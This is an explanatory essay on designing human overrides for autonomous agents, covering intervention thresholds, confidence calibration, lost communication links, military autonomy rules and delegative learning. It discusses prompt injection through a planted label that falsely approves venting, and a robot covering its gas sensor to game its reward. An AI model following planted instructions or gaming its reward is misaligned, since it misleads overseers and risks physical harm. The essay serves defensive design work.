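The published record is good, but it comes mainly from the organisations that developed the system. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground. Neither count is dated, which may explain the difference.

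Deciding what counts as a save can also be hard. The F-22 has a version that works differently, and Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits it with three saves and Lockheed Martin with only one. As with human overrides, nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. A count of saves also leaves out both needless recoveries and the crashes the system failed to prevent.

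Most agents will be harder to protect in this way than an aircraft flying too near the ground, because the ground stays where the map shows it and one familiar manoeuvre is nearly always the right response. Auto GCAS also must not act if a system that supports it fails, because bad navigation data could make it fly the aircraft into the ground. An attacker could exploit that sensible precaution to switch the protection off by making a working component look faulty.

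### How likely harm must be

Auto GCAS can wait until a crash is almost certain. Most triggers must be based on weaker evidence, so designers need to decide how probable harm must be before an override is worthwhile.

As before, let *p* be the probability of harm, *L* the loss it causes and *s* the cost of stopping. Let *e* be the probability that a stop prevents the harm. The expected loss is *pL* if nobody intervenes, and *s* + (1 − *e*)*pL* if somebody stops the agent. Stopping is better when it averts more loss than it costs, or *epL* > *s*. The threshold is therefore

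*p* > *s*/(*eL*)

An override is justified when the probability of harm exceeds the loss from overriding divided by the harm it would avert. If a stop causes a loss of 10 and has a 90% chance of preventing a harm of 1,000, the threshold is 10/900, or about 1.1%.

At that threshold, the agent would be right almost 99 times out of 100 when overridden, so many people would find the threshold low. But waiting until harm is as likely as not would set it far too high. At a 50% probability of harm, letting the agent continue leads to an average loss of 500, compared with 60 for stopping it.

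If stopping causes a loss of 40, as in the fast leak, the threshold rises to 4.4%. It also rises if the stop is less reliable, to 2% for the slow leak when the stop works only half the time. An unreliable stop averts less harm, so the danger must be greater to justify the loss from stopping. That doesn't make the danger more acceptable, and the better response is to repair the stop or use it sooner.

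The formula compares stopping now with not stopping at all. Often the operator could also wait a few seconds for better evidence, and whether they should depends on how *e* changes over time. An aircraft recovery remains almost certain to work until shortly before the last possible moment, so Auto GCAS loses little by waiting. A gas leak may become steadily harder to contain, in which case every minute spent confirming it makes the stop less useful.

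### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a trigger catches 95% of dangerous actions but also fires on 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 actions, it would catch an average of 9.5 of the 10 dangerous ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms on the 99,990 safe ones. Only about 0.94% of its alarms would be real.

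That is below the 1.1% threshold. If every alarm stopped the agent, the organisation would lose more from the stops than it saved from the harm they prevented:

| Trigger | False alarms | Cost of stops | Remaining harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Catches 95%, fires on 1% of safe actions | 1,000 | 10,090 | 1,450 | 11,540 |
| Catches 100%, fires on 1% of safe actions | 1,000 | 10,100 | 1,000 | 11,100 |
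| Catches 95%, fires on 0.1% of safe actions | 100 | 1,090 | 1,450 | 2,540 |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth would make this trigger usable, but perfect detection would not. Designers who test mainly on dangerous examples can easily miss this problem, because such tests barely measure false alarms.

They can also apply the trigger to fewer actions. If all 10 dangerous actions are among 1,000 that involve gas lines, a trigger limited to those 1,000 gives about 10 false alarms and 9.5 real ones. This requires knowing where the danger is, because the trigger would miss a dangerous action elsewhere.

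Another option is a milder response. If an alarm makes the robot pause and ask, with a loss of 1 instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 0.11%, provided the response prevents harm just as often. It may not, because people who see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one will tire of checking.

The right balance between false alarms and missed detections depends on how much harm each causes. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, which needs very few false alarms, with lift doors, which must almost never fail to detect a person in the way. A door that reopens needlessly is only a small annoyance. In hostile conditions, the error rates are also unstable because an adversary can deliberately provoke false alarms.

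### Agents' stated confidence

The threshold rule requires a probability, which language-model agents will give if asked. Using this estimate as the trigger is tempting, particularly for tasks where nobody can specify a physical limit. Some learning agents also use their own uncertainty to decide when to hand a choice to an adviser.

A useful confidence score should be calibrated, so that tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed about 80% of the time. It should also discriminate, giving successes higher scores than failures. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

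Kaddour and colleagues tested both properties on 100 difficult software tasks. One agent attempted each task, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt.

| Model | Actual success | Success predicted after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
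| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their confidence estimates separated successes from failures only slightly better than chance. Seeing the finished work did not seem to improve the estimates, although with 100 tasks the differences between estimates made before and after could be due to chance. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 70% or higher. A trigger that fired only when confidence fell below 70% would have missed those cases.

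Falling confidence was no better as a signal of failure. Confidence declined during 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but by similar amounts whether the task later succeeded or failed.

Other studies find the same overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues (2025), cited by Kaddour and colleagues, found it when models predicted their own success on coding tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting computer-terminal tasks, and all overestimated them, by 13 to 41 percentage points. The gap was slightly wider on the harder set of tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found more overconfidence on harder questions. A model's stated confidence may therefore be least reliable on hard tasks, where an override matters most.

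The most encouraging result comes from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied five models on long research tasks. Confidence stated at the final step separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the tasks, no measure tested scored above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

They think this is partly because agents often abandon one line of search for another, so early doubts concern an approach the agent later drops. In one run, the agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four steps, but it then found the right person and finished at 95%. An override triggered when confidence fell below 60% would have interrupted the agent just before it succeeded.

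It is unclear why final confidence worked so much better here than on the software tasks. One possible reason is that a research agent can often see whether an answer fits every clue, while plausible code may fail a test that the reviewer never sees. A good result on one kind of work is weak evidence that the same measure will work on another.

Training may improve the early signal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent for confidence that matches the eventual outcome. The agent became better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. That could help a manager decide which tasks need closer supervision, but not when to intervene. The evidence comes mostly from small models in text-based environments.

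Designers can correct an agent's overconfidence by comparing its past confidence scores with actual results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that confidence scores can help rank cases but do not work as probabilities without this correction. Kaddour and colleagues found that the correction removed almost all the average error for GPT-5.2-Codex.

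However, it did not make the model better at telling good work from bad. If the model's ability to do this is close to chance, a corrected score gives nearly every task the same probability, so a trigger based on it will fire almost always or almost never. Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs improved this ability for Gemini and Claude, though the gains were too small to be conclusive. It did not improve it for GPT.

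For now, low confidence can be a reasonable additional reason to ask a person, but high confidence should not cancel an alarm from another trigger or let the agent skip a required approval. Confidence at the end of a task is most useful when someone can reject the result and start again. Li and colleagues found that restarting after a low final confidence score worked better than interrupting partway through. Restarting does not help if the agent has already released gas or deleted a database.

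An agent's judgment about when to ask a human is also open to attack. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose in *Think Before You Act* that an agent consult written rules before every consequential action, then proceed, correct itself or refer the matter to a human. They argue that this makes compliance more robust than outside enforcement does, but acknowledge that a model can answer the same query differently on different runs and that hostile text can persuade it to break its rules. Such text could also persuade an agent that it has nothing to report, so at least one trigger for irreversible actions should work without the agent's cooperation.

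## Planning for lost, delayed or false communication

A remote override depends on a communication link that can fail. A jammer masks the signal with noise, distance weakens and delays it, and a power cut can shut down the network that carries it. Even when the link works, an operator with too many agents to watch may not answer in time.

Communication failures often come just when someone needs to intervene. An enemy jams the radio because an attack is under way. The explosion that makes the plant robot's work dangerous may also destroy the plant's network, and the robot's signal fades as it goes deeper into the building. A single event can also make many agents request help at once, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. If staff can answer 60 requests an hour and 90 arrive, the backlog after an hour is 30 and the next request waits half an hour.

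A link's average reliability doesn't show whether it will work when the operator needs to override the agent. Suppose a link works for 990 hours out of 1,000, and the operator needs to override the agent five times. If three of those occasions fall in the ten hours of outage, the override is available on only two of the five occasions, or 40%, although the link is up 99% of the time.

An operator who sends a stop command and receives no acknowledgement cannot tell whether the command or the acknowledgement was lost. Further acknowledgements do not solve this, because whoever sends the last message cannot know whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. The operator and the agent's designers can reduce its effects by agreeing in advance what the agent will do if it loses contact, so that the operator can predict its behaviour.

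### Standing orders for an agent out of contact

An agent can follow one of four standing orders when it loses contact:

| Order | Conditions that favour it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Standing still is safe and contact should return soon | The agent blocks an exit, runs out of power or falls into enemy hands |
| Return | The way back is open and the agent can navigate without the link | The way back has closed, or an adversary has falsified the agent's position |
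| Finish only what was already authorised | The task is short, and leaving it half done is worse than finishing | The reason for the task has gone and nobody can tell the agent |
| Continue with wider authority | Waiting would cause serious harm, and tests have covered the decisions the agent will face | An adversary can cut the link to give the agent more freedom |

Designers can combine these orders. The plant robot might finish closing a valve, wait two minutes for contact, then drive back to the last place where it had a signal. This is often better than returning all the way, because it may restore the operator's control within seconds. If the robot has asked to vent a tank and received no answer, it should not treat the silence as approval.

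The right order can also depend on why contact failed. In the earlier example of a fast leak, acting alone was better than stopping because the robot had only a 2% chance of picking the wrong valve. But someone jamming the link may also have switched the valve labels, and stopping is better once the chance of an error passes 4%. Giving the robot wider authority may therefore be right in an ordinary outage but a mistake under attack. The robot may be able to tell the two apart, since jamming usually raises the noise on a radio channel and distance does not. However, a careful adversary could make jamming look like a weak signal.

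### Lost links on uncrewed aircraft

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its lost-link procedure usually has several steps. After a set time without a signal, the aircraft changes its transponder code to tell air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. It may climb to regain a line of sight to the ground station. It then flies a planned route to a holding point and circles there. If the link has not returned when its fuel falls to a set reserve, it lands at a chosen site or comes down where it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

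The pilot gives controllers this plan before the flight. If the drone follows the planned route, controllers can keep other aircraft away from it, even if the route is poor. They can't do this if the drone improvises, so predictability matters more here than finding the best route.

Lost-link procedures can themselves fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its control link during a test in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

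Returning home has further risks in hostile conditions. A straight flight back can lead an enemy to the people who launched the drone. The drone also has to find its way home, and an adversary who jams the link may forge satellite navigation signals too. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone this way in 2011, by making it land in Iran as if at its own base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the engineer's claim remains unconfirmed.

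### Delayed supervision of spacecraft

Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed there in February 2021, the delay was about 11 minutes and the descent lasted about 7. By the time controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for roughly 4 minutes.

An override takes at least twice the one-way delay, because news of the problem has to reach the operator before the order can go back. With a delay of 20 minutes each way, a rover moving at 4 centimetres a second would travel almost 100 metres before the order reached it, even if the operator decided instantly. Controllers therefore rely on supervisory control and send plans in advance.

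When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it usually enters safe mode. It switches off equipment it does not need, turns its solar panels towards the sun and waits for instructions. This works well between planets, where little changes and nobody is attacking. Entering safe mode during a landing would destroy the spacecraft, so engineers design it to continue landing despite many faults that would otherwise trigger safe mode.

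A standing order can also protect an agent from its operators' mistakes. In July 2023, controllers mistakenly sent the Voyager 2 probe a command that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth, which cut off contact. NASA restored contact in early August by sending a powerful signal, then waited about 37 hours to learn that it had worked. If the signal had failed, the probe would still have realigned its antenna in October, because its programming includes regular resets.

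### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules described earlier come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, which requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", which a 2018 US government paper called a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise human judgement by deciding when, where and against what to launch a weapon, even without any contact with it afterwards.

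The directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It adds that this does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging targets.

Under the directive's rule on ending an engagement, described earlier, a weapon that loses contact may continue as long as it stays within the commander's limits, unless those limits require contact. If it cannot stay within them, it must stop, because it cannot get more operator input while jammed.

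The Department of Defense's 2012 version was more specific, requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost communications could engage only targets an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 text omits this clause. The practical change may be small, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, and would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Still, the old clause gave engineers a definite rule for lost contact, which a requirement for approval does not.

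Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against fast attacks. The 2023 text adds those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The operator must be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. On an uncrewed vessel, the operator normally needs a communication link to do this, and the directive gives no separate rule for losing that link. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though a recent law requires that Congress be notified of any waiver.

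The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered a new version within 90 days and requires annual reviews. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by late October. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either over a jammed link, so the Pentagon will have to decide whether limits set before launch are enough for a weapon out of contact to meet this standard.

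The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill for 2027. If enacted, the bill would make the phrase law but would not specify what it requires when contact fails.

### Autonomy under jamming

The main military argument for autonomy is that a weapon dependent on a communications link will be useless if the enemy can jam the link. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, says American forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons increasingly critical. It also objects to the phrase human "in the loop" because it implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack, since nobody can recall an artillery shell,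 for example. The article places human judgement before deployment, when someone authorises the use of force.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

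Critics want a minimum level of human control that applies regardless of military need. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to international talks on autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes growing calls for regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Read strictly, "meaningful human control" would mean that a weapon may no longer choose targets once it loses contact with its supervisor. Other readings are possible. British policy also uses the phrase, but says that human involvement should suit the context.

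The comparison with a shell is convincing for a missile that flies for two minutes towards warships on an empty sea. It is much weaker for a drone that searches for hours, because the person who launched it could not know who would be nearby when it found a target. The longer a weapon searches and the wider its search area, the less the person launching it can foresee. The directive requires limits on search time and area but sets no maximum for either.

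The directive covers weapons that need no human in the loop, and War on the Rocks points out that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Official assurances can make the rules sound stricter. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

It is also unclear how well people will monitor such systems in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. The evidence is limited because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage.

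The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Pentagon plans to have an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The Army aims to speed up fielding of several kinds of autonomous systems by fiscal year 2028, including systems for "autonomous fires".

### False orders

An operator can't rely on a working link for control if an adversary can use it too. In August 2023, somebody stopped about 20 trains in Poland by transmitting the railway's emergency stop signal, a sequence of three tones that cheap radio equipment could produce. The brakes worked as intended. An open signal is useful because railway staff can stop every train nearby without entering a code, but it also lets a stranger stop them.

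Authentication lets an agent check that an order came from somebody with the right key. In one common method, the operator's console combines the order with a secret key to produce a short code. The agent repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the order if the codes differ. An adversary who changes "hold" to "proceed" cannot produce the matching code, but could still record a genuine stop order and send it again later, so each order also needs a number that the agent accepts only once. If an enemy might capture the agent, designers can use digital signatures instead, so that the agent holds a key that can check orders but cannot create them.

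The authentication calculation takes a fraction of a second, but the human steps can take much longer. An operator may have to log in or find a security token, and a colleague who takes over in an emergency may have no key. Authentication proves only that the sender has the key. The sender may have stolen it, or may be a legitimate operator who has been deceived. Authentication also does not stop jamming.

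A two-person rule protects against a single stolen key or a single bad decision, because the agent acts only if two people approve. Suppose each of two operators has a 90% chance of responding within a minute, and an adversary has a 1% chance of stealing each one's key. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| | Either operator can give the order | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| At least one valid order within a minute | 99% | 81% |
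| Adversary can forge the order | About 2% | 0.01% |

Requiring an order from both operators, rather than either one, makes forgery about 200 times less likely but makes a timely order fail 19% of the time instead of 1%. That tradeoff is reasonable for permission to vent a tank, but not for an urgent stop. Designers can let either operator stop the robot where stopping is safe, and require both to restart it or widen its authority. If a forged stop could do serious harm, such as by shutting down a cooling pump, the stop command needs stronger protection.

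A genuine order can also arrive too late. An operator might approve venting the tank while the wind is blowing away from nearby houses, but a congested network might deliver the order 20 minutes later, when the wind has changed. If the approval expires after two minutes, the robot will discard it. The operator then has to reassess the situation and send a new order, which takes time. The expiry period also has to be longer than the normal delay. With a two-minute limit, every order to a Mars rover would expire before it arrived.

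Planners also have to decide who can disable or modify a system. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This closes off a route of attack and stops a supplier from vetoing a mission, but it could also remove a last resort if the government's own controls failed.

### Instructions hidden in an agent's inputs

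An attacker can give false orders to an agent built on a language model without breaking into the operator's channel. The model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and does not reliably distinguish between them. An attacker who can add text to a web page, email or file that the agent will read can disguise that text as an instruction, and the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

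Authenticating the operator does not prevent false messages from reaching a robot by other routes. Suppose an operator sends a robot at an industrial plant a genuine order to read the labels on a row of tanks, and an intruder has added a label stating that the control room has approved venting. The order passes every check, but the robot receives the false approval through its camera.

A better defence is to put the check outside the model. The vent's controller can keep the vent closed until it receives an authenticated approval, whatever the model outputs. But this protects only the actions that have such a check. Planted text can still affect what the agent does without approval and what it reports to the operator. An operator who trusts a false report may approve the venting with a valid key.

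### Authority that lapses unless renewed

Designers can make an agent's authority expire unless the operator keeps renewing it, much as a train's dead man's handle stops the train when the driver lets go. The operator can then withdraw authority by doing nothing, even if a stop order cannot get through. This also helps with an agent that runs on many machines, since nobody has to reach each one. The expiry timer should run on hardware or software that the agent cannot alter.

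The main choice is how long the authority should last. Suppose a console sends a renewal every 10 seconds and 5% of the messages are lost at random:

| Missed renewals before authority lapses | Longest time the agent can continue after its last renewal | Average false lapses in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 seconds | 6.8 |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 0.34 |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 0.02 |

Allowing one more missed message cuts false lapses to a twentieth but lets an unsupervised robot continue for another 10 seconds. Real message losses tend to cluster, for example when the robot goes behind a thick wall, so false lapses would be more common than in the table.

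Automatic renewals show that the console is working, but not that anyone is watching. Requiring the operator to press a button may not fix this, because a person who has to press it every 30 seconds may soon do so without looking.

Mistaking silence for a communication failure can be harmful. In April 1978, controllers sent Voyager 2 no commands for a week. This triggered a timer designed to detect a failed radio receiver, and the probe switched to its backup, which had a fault of its own. Soon after the probe switched back to the main receiver, that receiver failed permanently.

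An agent that fails closed stops when its authority lapses, so an adversary can stop it by jamming the link. An agent that fails open carries on, so jamming leaves it running without supervision. Better encryption does not remove this choice, because a jammer does not need to read or forge messages.

Designers can make the choice separately for each function. The plant robot's permission to vent tanks should fail closed, while a cooling pump it controls should keep running. An armed drone can lose its permission to fire and still fly home.

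An air-defence gun that loses contact with its operator is dangerous whether or not it keeps firing. If it stops (fails closed), jamming lets the next shell through, and if it continues (fails open), it may fire at a friendly aircraft with nobody able to stop it. A commander could let it fail open for a few minutes, and only against objects with the speed and path of a shell. This limits the harm from either error, but an enemy who learns the time limit can keep jamming until the time runs out.

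## Letting the agent hand decisions to an adviser

Suppose the plant robot reaches two unlabelled levers. One keeps cooling water flowing, and the other bursts the pipe and permanently ruins the plant. The robot cannot safely test them. If an adviser knows which is which, the robot can hand over the decision, watch what the adviser does and learn from it.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) reduces the problem to two states. The agent starts in the first state and earns a reward of 1 in every round in which it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to the second state, a trap where it can never earn anything again. In a second possible world, *a* is ruinous and *b* is safe. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before its first move, so every way of choosing that move does badly in at least one of them.

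Learning theorists measure such failures by regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. An agent learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average loss then shrinks towards zero. In the trap, the agent loses 1 every round, so its average loss never shrinks.

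Most proofs that an agent will learn avoid this problem through their assumptions. Some assume that the world has no traps, and some assume that the agent returns to the start after each attempt. Others measure regret only from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap counts as doing well because nothing better is available there. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for broad classes of environments on this basis eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless in a simulator, but it rules the algorithms out for surgery or a spacecraft if no simulator is accurate enough to train in.

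### Delegative reinforcement learning

In Kosoy's delegative version of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), the agent can act directly in each round or delegate to an adviser. If it delegates, it sees the adviser's choice and the state that follows.

The adviser does not have to be an expert, only "sane", which means two things:

- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and so never enters a trap.
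- In every state, the adviser takes an optimal action with a probability above some minimum, ε.

An adviser who picks at random among the safe actions can meet this standard. An agent that delegates every decision could therefore stay safe but earn very little reward, so it has to learn to do better than its adviser.

The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes how the world responds to actions and also how the adviser behaves in each state. The algorithm then works as follows:

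1. The agent gives every hypothesis the same probability.
2. At the start of each interval of rounds, it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current probabilities, and adopts the best policy for it.
3. Before each action, it checks all the surviving hypotheses. If any of them gives the adviser no chance of taking that action in that state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
4. After each round, it updates the probabilities to fit what it saw and discards any hypothesis that falls below a threshold, η.

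If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and it delegates to the adviser when no action passes.

The check works because the true hypothesis is normally among the survivors, so an action that passes is one the real adviser might take. A sane adviser never takes an action that leads to a trap, so the agent can treat the action as safe without knowing why it is.

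In the two-state example, suppose *a* is safe. The agent draws the wrong hypothesis and plans to take *b*. Under the other hypothesis, a sane adviser would never take *b*, so the agent delegates. The adviser takes *a*, which is impossible under the wrong hypothesis, so the agent discards that hypothesis. From then on it takes *a* by itself, having delegated once and lost nothing.

Usually the adviser's choice is less conclusive. Suppose the robot knows that *a* is safe, but *b* could be either a better action or a trap. The adviser takes *b* in 10% of delegations if it is better, and never takes it if it is a trap. If the robot sees the adviser take *b*, it knows that *b* is safe. Each time the adviser takes *a* instead, the robot considers *b* slightly more likely to be a trap. Starting from even odds with a threshold of 1%, the robot gives up on *b* after 44 delegations in which the adviser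 never takes it. If *b* is actually better, the chance of this is about 1%.

The robot loses only some reward through that mistake. Discarding a true hypothesis under which some action is a trap is more serious, because the agent may then take that action. Kosoy shows that with *N* hypotheses, the chance of ever discarding the true one is at most about η(*N* − 1). A lower threshold makes this less likely but requires more delegations. The agent is therefore guaranteed to avoid traps only with high probability, even if the adviser is perfectly sane.

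### How much delegation costs

Kosoy's agent values later rewards less than earlier ones, by a factor γ for each round of delay. This gives it a planning horizon, *H*, of roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds. If γ is 0.999, the horizon is about 1,000 rounds.

With well-chosen settings, total delegations grow no faster than the fourth root of the horizon, and regret grows no faster than the horizon's three-quarter power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the upper limit on delegations rises about 10-fold and the limit on lost reward about 1,000-fold. Per round, the limit on lost reward falls to about a tenth and the limit on delegations to about a thousandth.

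Delegations stay rare because the agent learns from each one. Its initial uncertainty, measured as information, is ln *N*, and each delegation reduces this by at least the order of ηε in expectation. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of the order of ln *N*/(ηε). This number grows with the horizon because the agent needs a lower threshold for a longer horizon.

The constants are large. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible loss, the bound on average regret is

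*C* [*N*⁶ ln *N* (1/ε + *A*)(*t* + 1) / *H*]^¼

Here *A* is the number of actions, *t* measures how bad a mistake can be when it does not lead to a trap, and *C* is a constant whose value the paper does not give. The bound grows as *N* to the power 1.5, so ten times as many hypotheses make it more than 30 times as large.

With 100 hypotheses, 5 actions, an adviser who acts optimally at least 10% of the time, and a *t* of 9, the bound stays above the greatest possible loss until the horizon passes about 7 × 10¹⁴ rounds, even if *C* is only 1. At one action a second, that would take 22 million years. One hundred hypotheses is also a small number, since ten valves that may each be mislabelled already give 1,024.

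Real performance could be far better, because the formula covers the worst case. In the two-state example, it gives no useful guarantee until the horizon exceeds about 130 rounds, although a single delegation is enough to resolve the uncertainty. The bounds show how the loss grows, but they are not useful for estimating how many advisers a plant will need.

The proof also applies only when the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite. The agent must see the state of the world at every step, and the designer must choose the settings in advance for a particular horizon. One of the hypotheses must be true about both the world and the adviser.

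### Corrupt states

So far, the adviser and the reward signal have been reliable in every state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a 2017 essay, adds corrupt states, in which neither is reliable. An earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives practical examples in which someone sabotages the channel from the operator to the agent, manipulates the operator, or replaces the operator.

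The agent itself might cause the corruption. If the plant robot earns reward for low gas readings, it could cover the sensor and collect the maximum reward forever. An agent that judged this policy by its reward signal would rate it as excellent.

The theory handles this by treating corruption as a loss in itself, whatever the signal reads afterwards. A suitable adviser never takes the agent out of the uncorrupted states. Since the adviser never covers the sensor, covering it fails the usual check, and the robot delegates instead. The hypotheses must also assign the same rewards in uncorrupted states, so that the signal means the same thing under all of them.

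This protects the adviser from the agent better than it protects either of them from an outsider. Someone who steals the adviser's key can corrupt the channel whatever the agent does. The proof relies on the agent being able to avoid corrupt states by choosing its actions well, which may be impossible in hostile conditions. The protections against false orders described earlier are therefore still necessary.

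### Dangers the adviser cannot avert alone

A sane adviser must also be able to deal with every danger already present. Suppose a tank in the plant has a small chance of exploding each minute until someone makes it safe. Every minute of delay loses some long-term value, so an adviser who doesn't know the quickest remedy is not sane in Kosoy's sense. The 2017 essay concedes that its requirement is unrealistic for humans and unsuitable for modelling the use of AI against catastrophes.

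A later variant divides the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. The adviser must be sane in the safe states, but in the dangerous ones it may lose a little long-term value each round. There must also be a way out of danger, each step of which the adviser would take at least occasionally.

One example works like a combination lock with 30 binary digits. Only one of about a billion sequences ends the danger, and each step carries a 1 in 24 million chance of disaster. The adviser can recognise the right sequence once it is in place, but otherwise enters and deletes digits at random, so on its own it will almost certainly fail. An agent with a list of ten candidates can enter each in turn and delegate the final step to the adviser. The whole process might take a few hundred steps and carry a risk of roughly 1 in 100,000.

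The adviser would fail alone, but the agent and the adviser succeed together because the agent's list shortens the search and the adviser confirms the answer. This works only because the right sequence is on the list.

The guarantee is also much weaker than it appears from these figures. If δ is the chance of disaster per round and τ the expected number of rounds needed to end the danger, the bound on lost value is proportional to δτ^¼*H*^¾. For a horizon of a million rounds, *H*^¾ is about 32,000, so the bound is useful only if the chance of disaster is well below 1 in 32,000 per round. It applies to a slow background danger and would be no use for a tank likely to burst within minutes.

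### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A finite list of hypotheses is hard to write for a robot that never sees exactly the same scene twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list with a measure of similarity. At each step, the agent meets a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, and the product of these payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

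The agent can reuse what it learns from the mentor because of an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the extra risk is at most a constant, *L*, times the distance between the two situations. The aim is for the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of those steps.

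Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks about a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even if the agent knows *L* and every future situation in advance.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions. The agent asks nothing in at least 90% of the sections, and there it is wrong about half the time. Each mistake adds a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, so after about 450,000 mistakes the agent has a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

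The solution is to limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. If the mentor vents a tank whenever its pressure passes some threshold, the agent can learn from one answer what to do across a range of pressures. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that class must be learnable when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues show that such a class is also learnable when mistakes can be catastrophic, provided the agent can ask for help and local generalisation holds.

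The algorithm has two parts. The first predicts the mentor's action by giving more weight to policies that matched earlier answers, which limits the number of mistakes. The second queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier query where the mentor took the predicted action, which limits the harm from each mistake.

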